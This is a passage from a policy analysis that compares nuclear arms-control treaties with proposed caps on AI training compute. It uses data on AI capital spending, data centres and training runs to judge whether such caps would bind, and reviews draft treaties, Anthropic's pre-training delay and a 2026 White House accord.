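| Russia | Add warheads to submarine missiles | 200–300 warheads | No estimate |

American submarines could in theory take 800 to 900 more warheads. But filling every missile would leave a submarine with no lightly loaded one for a limited strike, so planners would probably add only about half that many. Each boat would also have to return to port in turn to be loaded. SIPRI's figures imply that Russia's land-based missiles could take only 200 more warheads, half as many as in the table.

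Loading bombers, the fastest option, is a poor test of New START because the treaty's counting rule already let either country load them fully without changing its total. Loaded aircraft are also more exposed to accidents and terrorist attacks, which is reason enough to leave them empty. If the bombers are still unloaded in 2027, that will not be evidence of how the treaty's expiry affected forces.

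The options that New START did restrict take longer. If Washington had ordered a full submarine upload on 6 February 2026, some of the 14 boats might still have been waiting for their extra warheads in December. Nobody outside the government could have counted the new warheads, because the missile looks the same from outside and Russian inspectors no longer visit. A secret Russian upload would be at least as hard to detect. The lack of reported growth therefore rules out a large, announced build-up in 2026, but not a small or secret one.

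Producing new weapons takes even longer. The Federation of American Scientists says that both countries planned their new weapons assuming that neither would exceed New START's levels. The United States, for example, planned to put one warhead on each Sentinel, the missile due to replace the Minuteman III. If American numbers stay level for several years because the Pentagon ordered weapons to fit the treaty, the treaty is still affecting the force after its expiry.

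Industrial delays could produce the same result. In 2024 the Sentinel programme was at least 81 percent over budget, and its first test flight has slipped by about four years. Congress had required 80 plutonium cores for warheads by 2030, which Energy Department officials consider impossible. These delays would hold back a build-up even if no treaty had ever existed. They matter less for uploading, which uses warheads and missiles the United States already has.

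Such decisions can long outlast the conditions that produced them, as Howard's figures show. The Navy plans to replace its 14 submarines with 12 of a new class, each with 16 tubes. This will reduce the number of working tubes from 280 to 192, a cut of nearly a third that no ceiling requires. The hull's design fixes the number of tubes, so the Navy could add more only by building more submarines.

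Restraint also has two possible explanations. Perhaps neither government wants more deployed warheads. In that case New START's limit was not holding either of them back when it expired, and the codification view is right about recent years. Or each may want more but hold back because the other would respond. Lavrov's promise describes a policy of this second kind. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, gave the Senate a similar reason for American caution, warning that if the United States began adding warheads, Russia could pull ahead. If this explanation is right, the treaty's limits still restrain both governments, because each can use them to judge how far it can go without provoking the other.

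Growth would be easier to interpret. If either country deliberately went well above 1,550 warheads, the ceiling would have been binding for as long as that country would have obeyed it, whatever its motive. American officials who want more warheads mostly point to China, which New START did not cover, but the treaty would have blocked an increase aimed at China as well as one aimed at Russia. In June 2024 Pranay Vaddi, a White House arms control official, said that the United States might need more deployed warheads within years. The nuclear strategy that Biden approved that year did not order any, so the warhead ceiling was probably not limiting the United States at the time.

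Over the next few years, the most useful evidence from the United States will be what it does with its B-52s and submarine tubes. Restoring the bombers is cheap and Congress has already paid for work on the tubes, so if the Pentagon leaves both alone, a lack of money or time won't be a good explanation. For Russia, the most useful evidence will be the number of warheads on its missiles. Russia was at or near the warhead ceiling when it expired, and its missiles in service can carry several hundred more.

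## Where spending on AI computing is rising and where it is falling

A limit on AI computing, like an arms treaty, has to be judged against a baseline, which here is an estimate of how much computing power developers would use without the limit. Nearly every measure points to a rising baseline for AI computing, whereas service lives and production rates pointed to a falling one for Russia's missiles. The main exception is the computing power used for the final training run of a single model, which fell at OpenAI in 2025 while the company's total computing power grew about fourfold.

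Computing capacity is usually given in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers first pre-train a language model to predict text, then improve it in post-training, which now relies heavily on reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and developers adjust it towards the attempts that succeed.

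| Quantity | Newest figure | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | Over $210 billion, July–September 2026 | Up 84% in a year |
| Largest known data centre | 1.5 million H100-equivalents, November 2026 | Leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, 2019–2025 |
| Largest known training run | About 5 × 10²⁶ operations (Grok 4, 2025) | Fivefold growth a year since 2020 |
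| Post-training's share of a training run | About 1% until late 2024; unknown for closed models of 2026 | Rising |
| Computing power for running models | About half of OpenAI's total in 2025 | Grew faster than research and training in 2025 |

For *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), Fitzgerald compiled the spending figures from company results. The growth rate for leading systems comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). The rest are estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) gives the data-centre figure and the growth in training compute.

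### Capital spending

The four companies raised their spending plans for 2026 during the year. Fitzgerald's figures are in billions of dollars.

| Company | Plan in January | Plan in July | Plan in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | Over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | Over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

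Only Microsoft cut spending, by $5 billion, because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. It still had the money and reasons to buy that capacity.

These totals include more than AI. Amazon's cloud business, for example, accounted for about $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent from July to September. But Alphabet said the vast majority of its spending went to technical infrastructure to support AI.

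The companies expect to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely. Bank of America estimates that the large data-centre operators will spend as much as $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, plans to raise its spending from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

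A shortage of cash is the most likely reason for a reversal in spending. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies invested $496.7 billion and took in $498 billion in cash from their operations, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. A year earlier, their operating cash had exceeded their investment by $144 billion. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back their own shares, after spending more than $66 billion on buybacks in the first nine months of 2025. From July to September, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more cash than they took in. It was Meta's first such quarter since it went public in 2012.

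Investors cut Alphabet's market value by nearly $500 billion in one day after its October results, *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth* reports (Love and Soper, 2026), but the company kept its spending plan. Five large technology companies also issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months, so lenders were still willing to fund spending that operating cash could not cover. Russia's missile makers had no comparable source of money in the 1990s. If lenders become less willing, the technology companies' plans for 2027 could shrink quickly.

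### The largest data centres

Pilz and colleagues assembled data on about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. In the leading systems, the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, so total performance grew about 2.5-fold a year. The largest system in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, a hardware cost of $7 billion and a power demand of about 300 megawatts. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, though it probably includes a larger share of the very largest systems.

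By November 2026 the largest known site was Colossus 2, in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That was 7.5 times the capacity of the original Colossus 20 months earlier, while the previous trend would have produced an increase to about 4.6 times.

Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger than the current record holder until the second half of 2027, according to posts reproduced in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. It expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If it does, the size of the largest site will have grown about 2.8-fold a year since March 2025, slightly faster than the trend that Pilz and colleagues found. A site this big takes about two years to build, so the record rises in jumps, and a year without a new record would be weak evidence that developers wanted less computing.

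Electricity could slow this growth more permanently. Pilz and colleagues extend their trends to 2030 and project a system with two million chips that costs $200 billion and draws 9 gigawatts. They think the industry can probably supply the chips and the money, but no existing industrial facility uses that much power. Developers could spread one training run over several sites, so a power shortage would limit the size of a site more than the size of a run.

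### The largest training runs

Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold growth a year has a 90 percent range of four to six. Its earlier study, *Training compute of frontier AI models*, found four- to fivefold growth and recommended that range as the baseline for the future, before accounting for bottlenecks.

The trend is much less certain for 2026. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, from a year earlier, as the largest known training run. No reliable public estimate exists for the closed models (those with undisclosed details) that leading companies released in 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on closed models are limited after early 2025. The figure of "fivefold a year since 2020" therefore mostly describes growth before then.

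One guess, from the LessWrong forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, is 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for a 2026 model, "probably Mythos 5", another Anthropic model. Fivefold growth from Grok 4 would give about twice as much after a year, 2.5 × 10²⁷. No public information confirms the guess, but if it is right, growth has slowed.

Developers could do larger training runs with the chips they have, so the size of a run depends on how they choose to use their chips as well as on how many they own. If xAI used all of Colossus 2 for 90 days, at the 40 percent efficiency that Pilz and colleagues assume for training, it could perform about 9 × 10²⁷ operations in 8-bit arithmetic, or 18 times the estimate for Grok 4. In 16-bit arithmetic, which runs at half that speed, it could perform nine times the estimate. Pilz and colleagues found a similar gap throughout 2019–2025, when the largest company systems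 had about ten times the performance that the largest runs needed.

### Why GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Training compute had previously grown roughly 100-fold with each whole-number GPT generation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* puts the pre-training that this pattern implied for GPT-5 at 10²⁷ operations.

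Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much computing power for pre-training as for post-training. New reinforcement-learning methods then made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer could use these methods to cut pre-training tenfold and get the same performance. Suppose a model takes $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, the developer could match its performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, which cuts the total from $202 million to $22 million.

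OpenAI could have made a still better model by applying the new methods to one as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI says it didn't have time. Post-training a larger model takes more experiments and more good training data, and OpenAI was under pressure from rivals, including Anthropic, whose models were better at coding. OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

OpenAI's total use of computing power probably still rose. Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on computing for research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, though these numbers rest on press reports of OpenAI's projections. Most of this spending does not go to final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share for those runs at 9.6 percent for OpenAI in 2024. The share was 12.3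 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending before listing their shares. The rest pays for experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never release.

If final runs made up the same share of a company's research computing spending as they did at OpenAI in 2024, the company could shrink those runs by 90 percent and reduce its research computing bill by less than 9 percent. Their share would be somewhat higher if measured in operations instead of dollars, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

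OpenAI had found a cheaper way to make a better model; nothing had worn out, and it was not short of money in the way Russia was. Epoch AI expected the dip in training compute to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but there is no estimate of its training compute, so nobody outside the company can check the prediction.

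### From pre-training to reinforcement learning

The dip was likely to be temporary because post-training started from a small base. If pre-training takes 100 units of computing and post-training takes one, tripling the post-training adds only 2 percent to the run. Once post-training also takes 100 units, tripling it doubles the whole run. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate it would catch up with pre-training in eight months, and after that it could keep growing as fast only if total computing power grew to match.

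How far leading developers have shifted computing power toward post-training is unknown. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, wrote in January that these developers were concentrating on reinforcement learning while still refining pre-training. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a post on a marketing company's blog, claims that post-training now uses more computing power than pre-training at the leading developers. Its clearest evidence is a disclosure by the coding-software company Cursor that reinforcement learning on its model Composer 1.5 used more computing power than pre-training the base model. One Cursor model is little evidence of what OpenAI or Anthropic do.

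Some experimental evidence supports the shift. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compared ways of dividing a fixed computing budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. With small budgets, it was best to put nearly everything into pre-training, because reinforcement learning achieved little with a weak model. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose. But the experiments used small models, the smallest with 20 million parameters, so they are a weak guide to the best division for a leading model.

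A slowdown seems most plausible in pre-training. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Toby Ord argues that developers have made very little progress in scaling up pre-training since GPT-4. GPT-4.5 scaled it up tenfold, he writes, and OpenAI then quietly retired the model. He also thinks reinforcement learning is a very inefficient substitute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin and that the methods have probably become much more efficient since the first reasoning models. Neither side has figures for the closed models of 2026.

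### Running the models

OpenAI has disclosed more about its total capacity than other developers. Its data centres had about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts the 2024 and 2025 figures to 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. About half of this capacity ran models for customers in 2025, a larger share than in 2024, so OpenAI's capacity for running models must have grown faster than its total capacity. If the yearly shares also held in December, it probably grew at least four-and-a-half-fold between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025.

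Most of Anthropic's computing expenses in 2025 went to research and training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Other developers may divide their computing differently. No comparable split is public for 2026. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

Newer chips also do more of this work per operation. The capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, rose 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity rose 2.6-fold, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Companies may not have used all of that capacity, but demand seems strong. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, and Meta told investors in October that Muse, its new AI agent app, is "very compute-intensive to run".

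### A fleet that grows more slowly and a fleet that shrinks

Higher rents and Microsoft's late deliveries are signs that demand exceeds supply. Growth in the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has already slowed, from a peak of about sixfold a year in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since then.

Growth in computing capacity may slow further at the leading developers. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025, so they can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share. Epoch AI calculates that two companies with a 20 percent share, quadrupling their capacity each year while the world's triples, would have about 80 percent within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as chip production. For the quadrupling to continue, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, starting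 from around a trillion dollars. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. In a study of training times, Epoch AI warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. According to Pilz and colleagues, the best company systems became about three times faster each year and runs became 1.4 times longer, which together give 4.2-fold growth a year. Without longer runs, growth would fall to threefold a year.

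A shortage of chips or power reduces the number of chips that companies add, but the chips they already have keep working. The baseline therefore still rises, though more slowly than developers would like. In Russia, by contrast, decay shrank the missile force because the country retired far more missiles than it added.

Alphabet told investors in October that its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years, and its data centres seven to 40. It uses these figures to spread the cost of a purchase over time in its accounts, and a chip may last longer or become uneconomic sooner. There seems to be no good public estimate of how many chips companies scrap each year.

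Retiring old chips matters little while purchases grow quickly, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose every chip lasts exactly six years and the computing power a company buys has been growing 2.5-fold a year. Its fleet then has about 1.7 times the computing power of its latest year's purchases, because nearly all of it is new. The oldest chips, due to retire next year, provide only 0.6 percent of the fleet's computing power, so purchases would have to fall by about 99 percent before the fleet shrank that year. If chips lasted only three years, about a tenth of the fleet's computing power would retire, and purchases would have to fall by 84 percent.

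Flat spending would not stop the company's fleet from growing either. If its hardware lasts six years and it buys the same amount of computing power every year, the fleet would grow to 3.6 times its present size over the next five years before levelling off. In practice, a flat budget would buy more computing power each year, since the amount a dollar buys has risen by 49 percent a year since 2023. Epoch AI also expects the world's stock of computing power to keep growing for years if spending stays flat.

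Russia retired its Typhoon submarines early because they had no working missiles to carry. Companies short of electricity may also retire chips before they fail, but because better replacements are available. The leading AI systems deliver about 34 percent more computing per watt each year. At that rate, a data centre that replaced six-year-old chips with new ones could do nearly six times as much work with the same power supply.

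## Whether a cap on AI training compute would force a change

If training runs keep growing as they have since 2020, a cap set at today's largest run would, within a year, keep runs far smaller than they would otherwise have been. A cap far below today's runs would force developers to use less training compute even if growth stopped. Either cap would slow AI less than the reduction in training compute suggests, because developers can also improve their models with better algorithms or put their chips to other uses.

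### What the proposals would limit

A cap on training compute forbids runs above a set size, but a compute threshold may only place conditions on them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed agreements, found that they commonly set a level of training compute and regulate the models above it. A developer that crosses such a threshold may have to test its model or ask for approval, but if it meets the conditions it can train as large a model as it likes.

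The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, has published a very strict cap in a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations and limit further training of existing models to 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Within 120 days, owners would have to place every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10²⁴ operations in training, and the draft would let people keep using these models.

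Miotti (2023) had proposed the same ceiling of 10²⁴ two years earlier in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, with yearly conferences to review it. He expected governments to lower the ceiling as algorithms improved.

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) suggests a much higher cap, 10²⁷ operations, as an example. The cap would begin with the American government asking companies to stop any new training run that might exceed it. Aguirre adds a limit of 10²⁰ operations a second for running a model, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. OpenAI was probably using several times that many to serve customers at the end of 2025, so this limit could restrict a popular model if all its copies were counted together.

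Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of its computing power, rather than the absolute amount, that a company could use for research and development that makes models more capable. The cap would be 15 percent, and an independent auditor would check the company's reports.

Counting rules matter here as they did for bombers. Some developers use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Under Aguirre's rule, the small model's total includes the larger model's training. A model distilled with 10²⁵ operations from one trained with 10²⁷ would therefore break his limit of 10²⁷, although its own training used only 1 percent of the allowance. But discarded trial models do not count. A developer could train ten models with 9 × 10²⁶ operations each, keep the best and declare a tenth of the computation it had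 used.

### How deep each cap would be

The table shows how far below the baseline each cap would hold the largest training run. The starting point is Grok 4, the largest known run, at 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The 10²⁸ cap is a hypothetical example of a cap set above any run developers have done.

| Cap | After one year of fivefold growth | After two years of fivefold growth | After two years of doubling | If growth stops |
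|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 99.96% | 99.99% | 99.95% | 99.8% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 80% | 96% | 75% | 0% |
| 10²⁷ | 60% | 92% | 50% | 0% |
| 10²⁸ | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown fourfold to sixfold a year. If that growth continued, a cap at Grok 4's level would require a training run to use 75 to 83 percent less compute after one year than it would without the cap, and 94 to 97 percent less after two.

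A cap of 10²⁴ would force a change under almost any forecast, so nobody could reasonably say that it merely recorded a decline already under way. The largest run would have to shrink 500-fold before the cap stopped binding, which would take nine years even if its size halved every year. By comparison, the official count of Soviet and then Russian warheads fell by only 62 percent in 19 years.

Whether a cap at today's level would force a change depends entirely on how much compute developers are forecast to use without it. It would require no change if they lost interest in larger training runs, as OpenAI briefly did. If governments had capped training compute at the level of GPT-4.5 in the spring of 2025, GPT-5, released that August, would have complied without any change to OpenAI's plans, and an observer might have credited the treaty with the reduction. The same cap would have blocked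 Grok 4, which used more compute. START I's limit on throw-weight also affected the parties unevenly.

A cap on training compute at today's level would hold compute 80 percent below the projected trend after a year, but it looks like no cut at all if the baseline is the level at signing. In arms control, using that baseline tended to have the opposite effect, making treaties look deeper than they were, because planned forces were already shrinking. Scher and colleagues use it when they cite START I as a precedent and write that it required each side to phase out more than 4,000 warheads. The Congressional Budget Office compared the treaty with American plans as of 1991 and estimated its effect on American forces at about 1,100 warheads.

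Even the size of today's largest training run is uncertain. Grok 4 dates from July 2025, and fivefold yearly growth since then would put the largest run at about 5 × 10²⁷ by December 2026. The forum guess for Anthropic's Mythos 5 was 1.3 × 10²⁷. If Grok 4 is still the largest run, a cap of 10²⁷ signed now would leave half the allowance unused. The same cap would require an immediate cut of about 23 percent if the forum guess is right, or 80 percent if the growth estimate is right. Negotiators could not tell which case applies without figures that the companies keep private.

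A cap set above all current plans can soon require cuts. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a ceiling of 10²⁸ would require no cut in the first year, a 20 percent cut after two years and an 84 percent cut after three. In March 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* gave 10²⁶ as an example of a threshold above the frontier. Four months later, Grok 4 had used five times as much. The paper may already have underestimated the frontier when it appeared, and anyone who writes a number into a treaty risks the same error.

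Larsen and Dean's cap works differently because it limits the share of a company's computing power used to make models more capable. Their illustrative company uses 64 percent for this work, so a limit of 15 percent would cut it by 77 percent at once, whether or not the company was growing. But the amount allowed under the cap would rise with the company's total computing power. If that total quadrupled in a year from 100 units to 400, roughly the growth OpenAI had in 2025, the company could use 60 units for this work, compared with 64 before the cap. That would still be far less than it would have used without the cap.

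This fits Larsen and Dean's rough estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent disaster and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

### If the cap covers only pre-training

A cap on pre-training alone would leave post-training free to grow. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for pre-training this year, and a treaty sets that as the limit. Next year it has 500 units for training. If it planned to use 100 for pre-training and 400 for reinforcement learning, the cap doesn't change its plans, even though its training compute is growing as fast as the old trend. If it planned to use 300 for pre-training and 200 for reinforcement learning, it has to move 200 units to reinforcement learning, but it can still use all 500.

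In the second case, the cap changes the kind of training without reducing the amount. The developer would get a worse model for its 500 units if reinforcement learning is as inefficient as Toby Ord believes, but would lose little if the method has improved as much as Epoch AI suspects.

Scher and colleagues avoid this gap by counting any process that adjusts a model's parameters, including reinforcement learning. Their cap on training runs would still leave most research computing unrestricted. In 2024, OpenAI spent less than a tenth of its research computing budget on final training runs. A company barred from large final runs might use the spare chips to look for better methods or to run existing models longer on each problem.

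### Better algorithms under a cap

The number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of performance has fallen by about two-thirds each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. Models would therefore keep improving under a fixed cap. If research continued at that pace, within six years a training run of 10²⁴ operations would match one of 5 × 10²⁶ today.

A cap at today's level would slow progress more modestly. Developers now gain fivefold a year from larger training runs and threefold from better algorithms, or 15-fold together. The cap would end the gain from larger runs but not the gain from algorithms, so developers would need about two and a half years to make the 15-fold gain they now make in one.

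To hold capabilities steady, governments would have to lower the cap by two-thirds every year. A cap of 10²⁴ operations would fall below 10²² in a little over four years. Sixteen H100 chips can perform that many operations in about a week, so governments would have to police equipment that costs about half a million dollars. A single discovery can also cancel the effect of several reviews of the cap. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed for the same performance about sevenfold.

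A compute cap would itself slow the search for better algorithms, because researchers need computing power to test ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past innovations and calculated how many would have been possible under various caps. Their compute needs vary so widely that even doubling a cap made relatively little difference. Excluding innovations that need hardly any compute, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations if past growth continues, so a cap at that level would allow about half of them.

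For this reason Scher and colleagues would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence and allow only approved methods in runs above 10²² FLOP. They estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. To find violations, they would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services. The research ban makes their treaty much deeper than a compute cap alone would, but it is also much harder to check than a ban on large runs.

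Russia similarly made up for having fewer missiles by putting more warheads on each one, until New START's separate limit on warheads stopped it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed something like a warhead limit for AI. Developers would agree not to pass certain levels of perplexity and other measurements until they could better understand and monitor their models (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A developer that found a better algorithm would reach such a limit with fewer operations but would still be bound by it.

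Pachocki gave no starting level or date, so nobody can calculate how deep his limit would be. Perplexity may also miss some of what reinforcement learning adds, because that training rewards completing tasks, not predicting text accurately. Like him, Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities, but they settled on compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it.

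### Whether governments would sign a cap that binds

If the codification view also holds for AI, governments will sign only caps that require them to give up little. This is an inference from the arms case, based on the selection argument of Downs and colleagues.

Scher and colleagues come close to making the selection argument themselves. They concede that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to halt AI development, and that their treaty would give up the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Their draft sets a very deep cap and has no signatories. Six large technology companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, which doesn't compel them to do anything. The selection argument predicts both outcomes, though two documents are a small sample.

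Governments do sometimes sign deep limits. Scher and colleagues point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required its parties to scrap dozens of large warships, though Downs and colleagues used the same treaty to show that deep limits are hard to keep. Scher and colleagues also expect governments to accept much higher costs once they understand the danger. Public opinion may already be moving that way. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

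The constraint view is stronger for AI than it was for Russia because investment in AI is rising. Russian missiles would have disappeared even without a treaty, but chips are accumulating and companies plan to buy more. A cap that seems easy to meet when governments sign it can therefore require a deep cut two years later without further negotiation. Governments that will accept only easy promises might agree to an effective cap if they do not foresee how fast it will tighten, or if they care more about what it requires this year.

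The same growth would make the treaty harder to sustain. In the model that Downs and colleagues used, deeper cuts need longer punishments to deter cheating. A cap at today's level would require no cut at first, but within two years it would hold compute 96 percent below its uncapped level, so penalties sufficient at signing could soon be too weak. A government that had signed because the cap was easy would also have more reason each year to leave.

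Some people want a loose limit anyway, as preparation for a tighter one. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that all the strongest systems for checking nuclear treaties had followed weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range missiles. Larsen and Dean similarly argue that their audited reports would help lawmakers write a mandatory rule faster, because companies would have already built and tested the process.

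The forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that companies devote a quarter of their computing to safety once models score 205 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, where GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The author admits this limit is inadequate, calling it almost a joke compared with plans that would limit research to less than a fifth of computing power, but thinks companies might agree to it and so set a precedent.

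New START partly supports these arguments, because its warhead ceiling required no cuts from Russia in 2011 but probably forced it to remove warheads by 2018. It could do so only because it stayed in force, whereas START II and SORT never reached the dates when their limits would have applied. A loose ceiling can also hold back further cuts, as when Congress made START I's limits a minimum and blocked reductions that the Pentagon wanted. Politicians might likewise treat every training run below a ceiling of 10²⁸ operations as safe, and resist a tighter rule until a rival country accepted it.

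### The pauses and the accord of 2026

George W. Bush announced a range for the number of American warheads in November 2001, and SORT set the same range six months later. AI companies also took some steps on their own in 2026, and supporters of regulation hope that laws or treaties will follow.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on slowing AI development. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve alignment, meaning how closely the model's behaviour follows its developers' intentions. Smaller research projects continued, and according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei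 acknowledged that they would make up for some but not all of the delay.

If training compute grows fivefold a year, the largest run gets about 20 percent bigger in six weeks. If Anthropic also delayed every later run by six weeks, its runs would stay about 17 percent smaller than they would have been without the delays. If it instead used the time to gather more chips and trained a larger model in January, the delay might not reduce the scale of its training at all.

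Anthropic has named a date but no ceiling on training compute, so a treaty could not simply restate a limit the company had already set. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposes five principles for American legislation, none of which sets a fixed limit on training compute. However, regulators could block the training of models that fell short of safety standards for their level of capability.

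Amodei's nearest equivalent to Bush's announcement is a waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make the next generation more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long, and to cover competitors that have promised nothing. Such a law would do much more than record what companies already do. And if Anthropic adopted its own rule partly to prepare for legislation, as Amodei's description of "first steps" suggests, the expected law helped bring about that rule.

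Outsiders also cannot check Anthropic's baseline. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the personal blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The post still accepts that something moved, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in an October stock-market filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The Congressional Budget Office could compare START I with the Pentagon's earlier plans, but there is no comparable public schedule for a private company's training runs.

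The White House accord is even further from a unilateral cut. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed it on 29 September. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator of American national-security agreements with companies points out that the signers "believe" each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. Their only firm promises are to meet regularly and establish standards. SORT had few rules, but it did set a numerical limit and a deadline. The accord could lead to audits that a later cap would need, which would make it a precedent for verification more than for reductions.

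Unilateral restraint might spread in AI, whereas Bush could not shrink Russia's arsenal by retiring Peacekeeper missiles. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil from and worse algorithms to steal. Even so, Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

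### Where the comparison with arms treaties fails

START I and New START limited two countries that owned most of the world's nuclear weapons. New START lasted 15 years without China. An AI cap would have to cover many developers, and a single one outside it could undo its effect. Scher and colleagues think that even a pact between the United States and China would hold only until the next developer caught up, probably within a couple of years, if it weren't enforced elsewhere. As algorithms improve, more countries and companies will be able to train any given model.

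AI also advances much faster than arms control negotiations. Negotiators took nine years to reach START I, and its final limits applied seven years after it took effect. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a ceiling set at today's level would require an 80 percent cut after a year of talks. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the treaty's technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it, so either country could keep the old threshold while better algorithms made it less effective.

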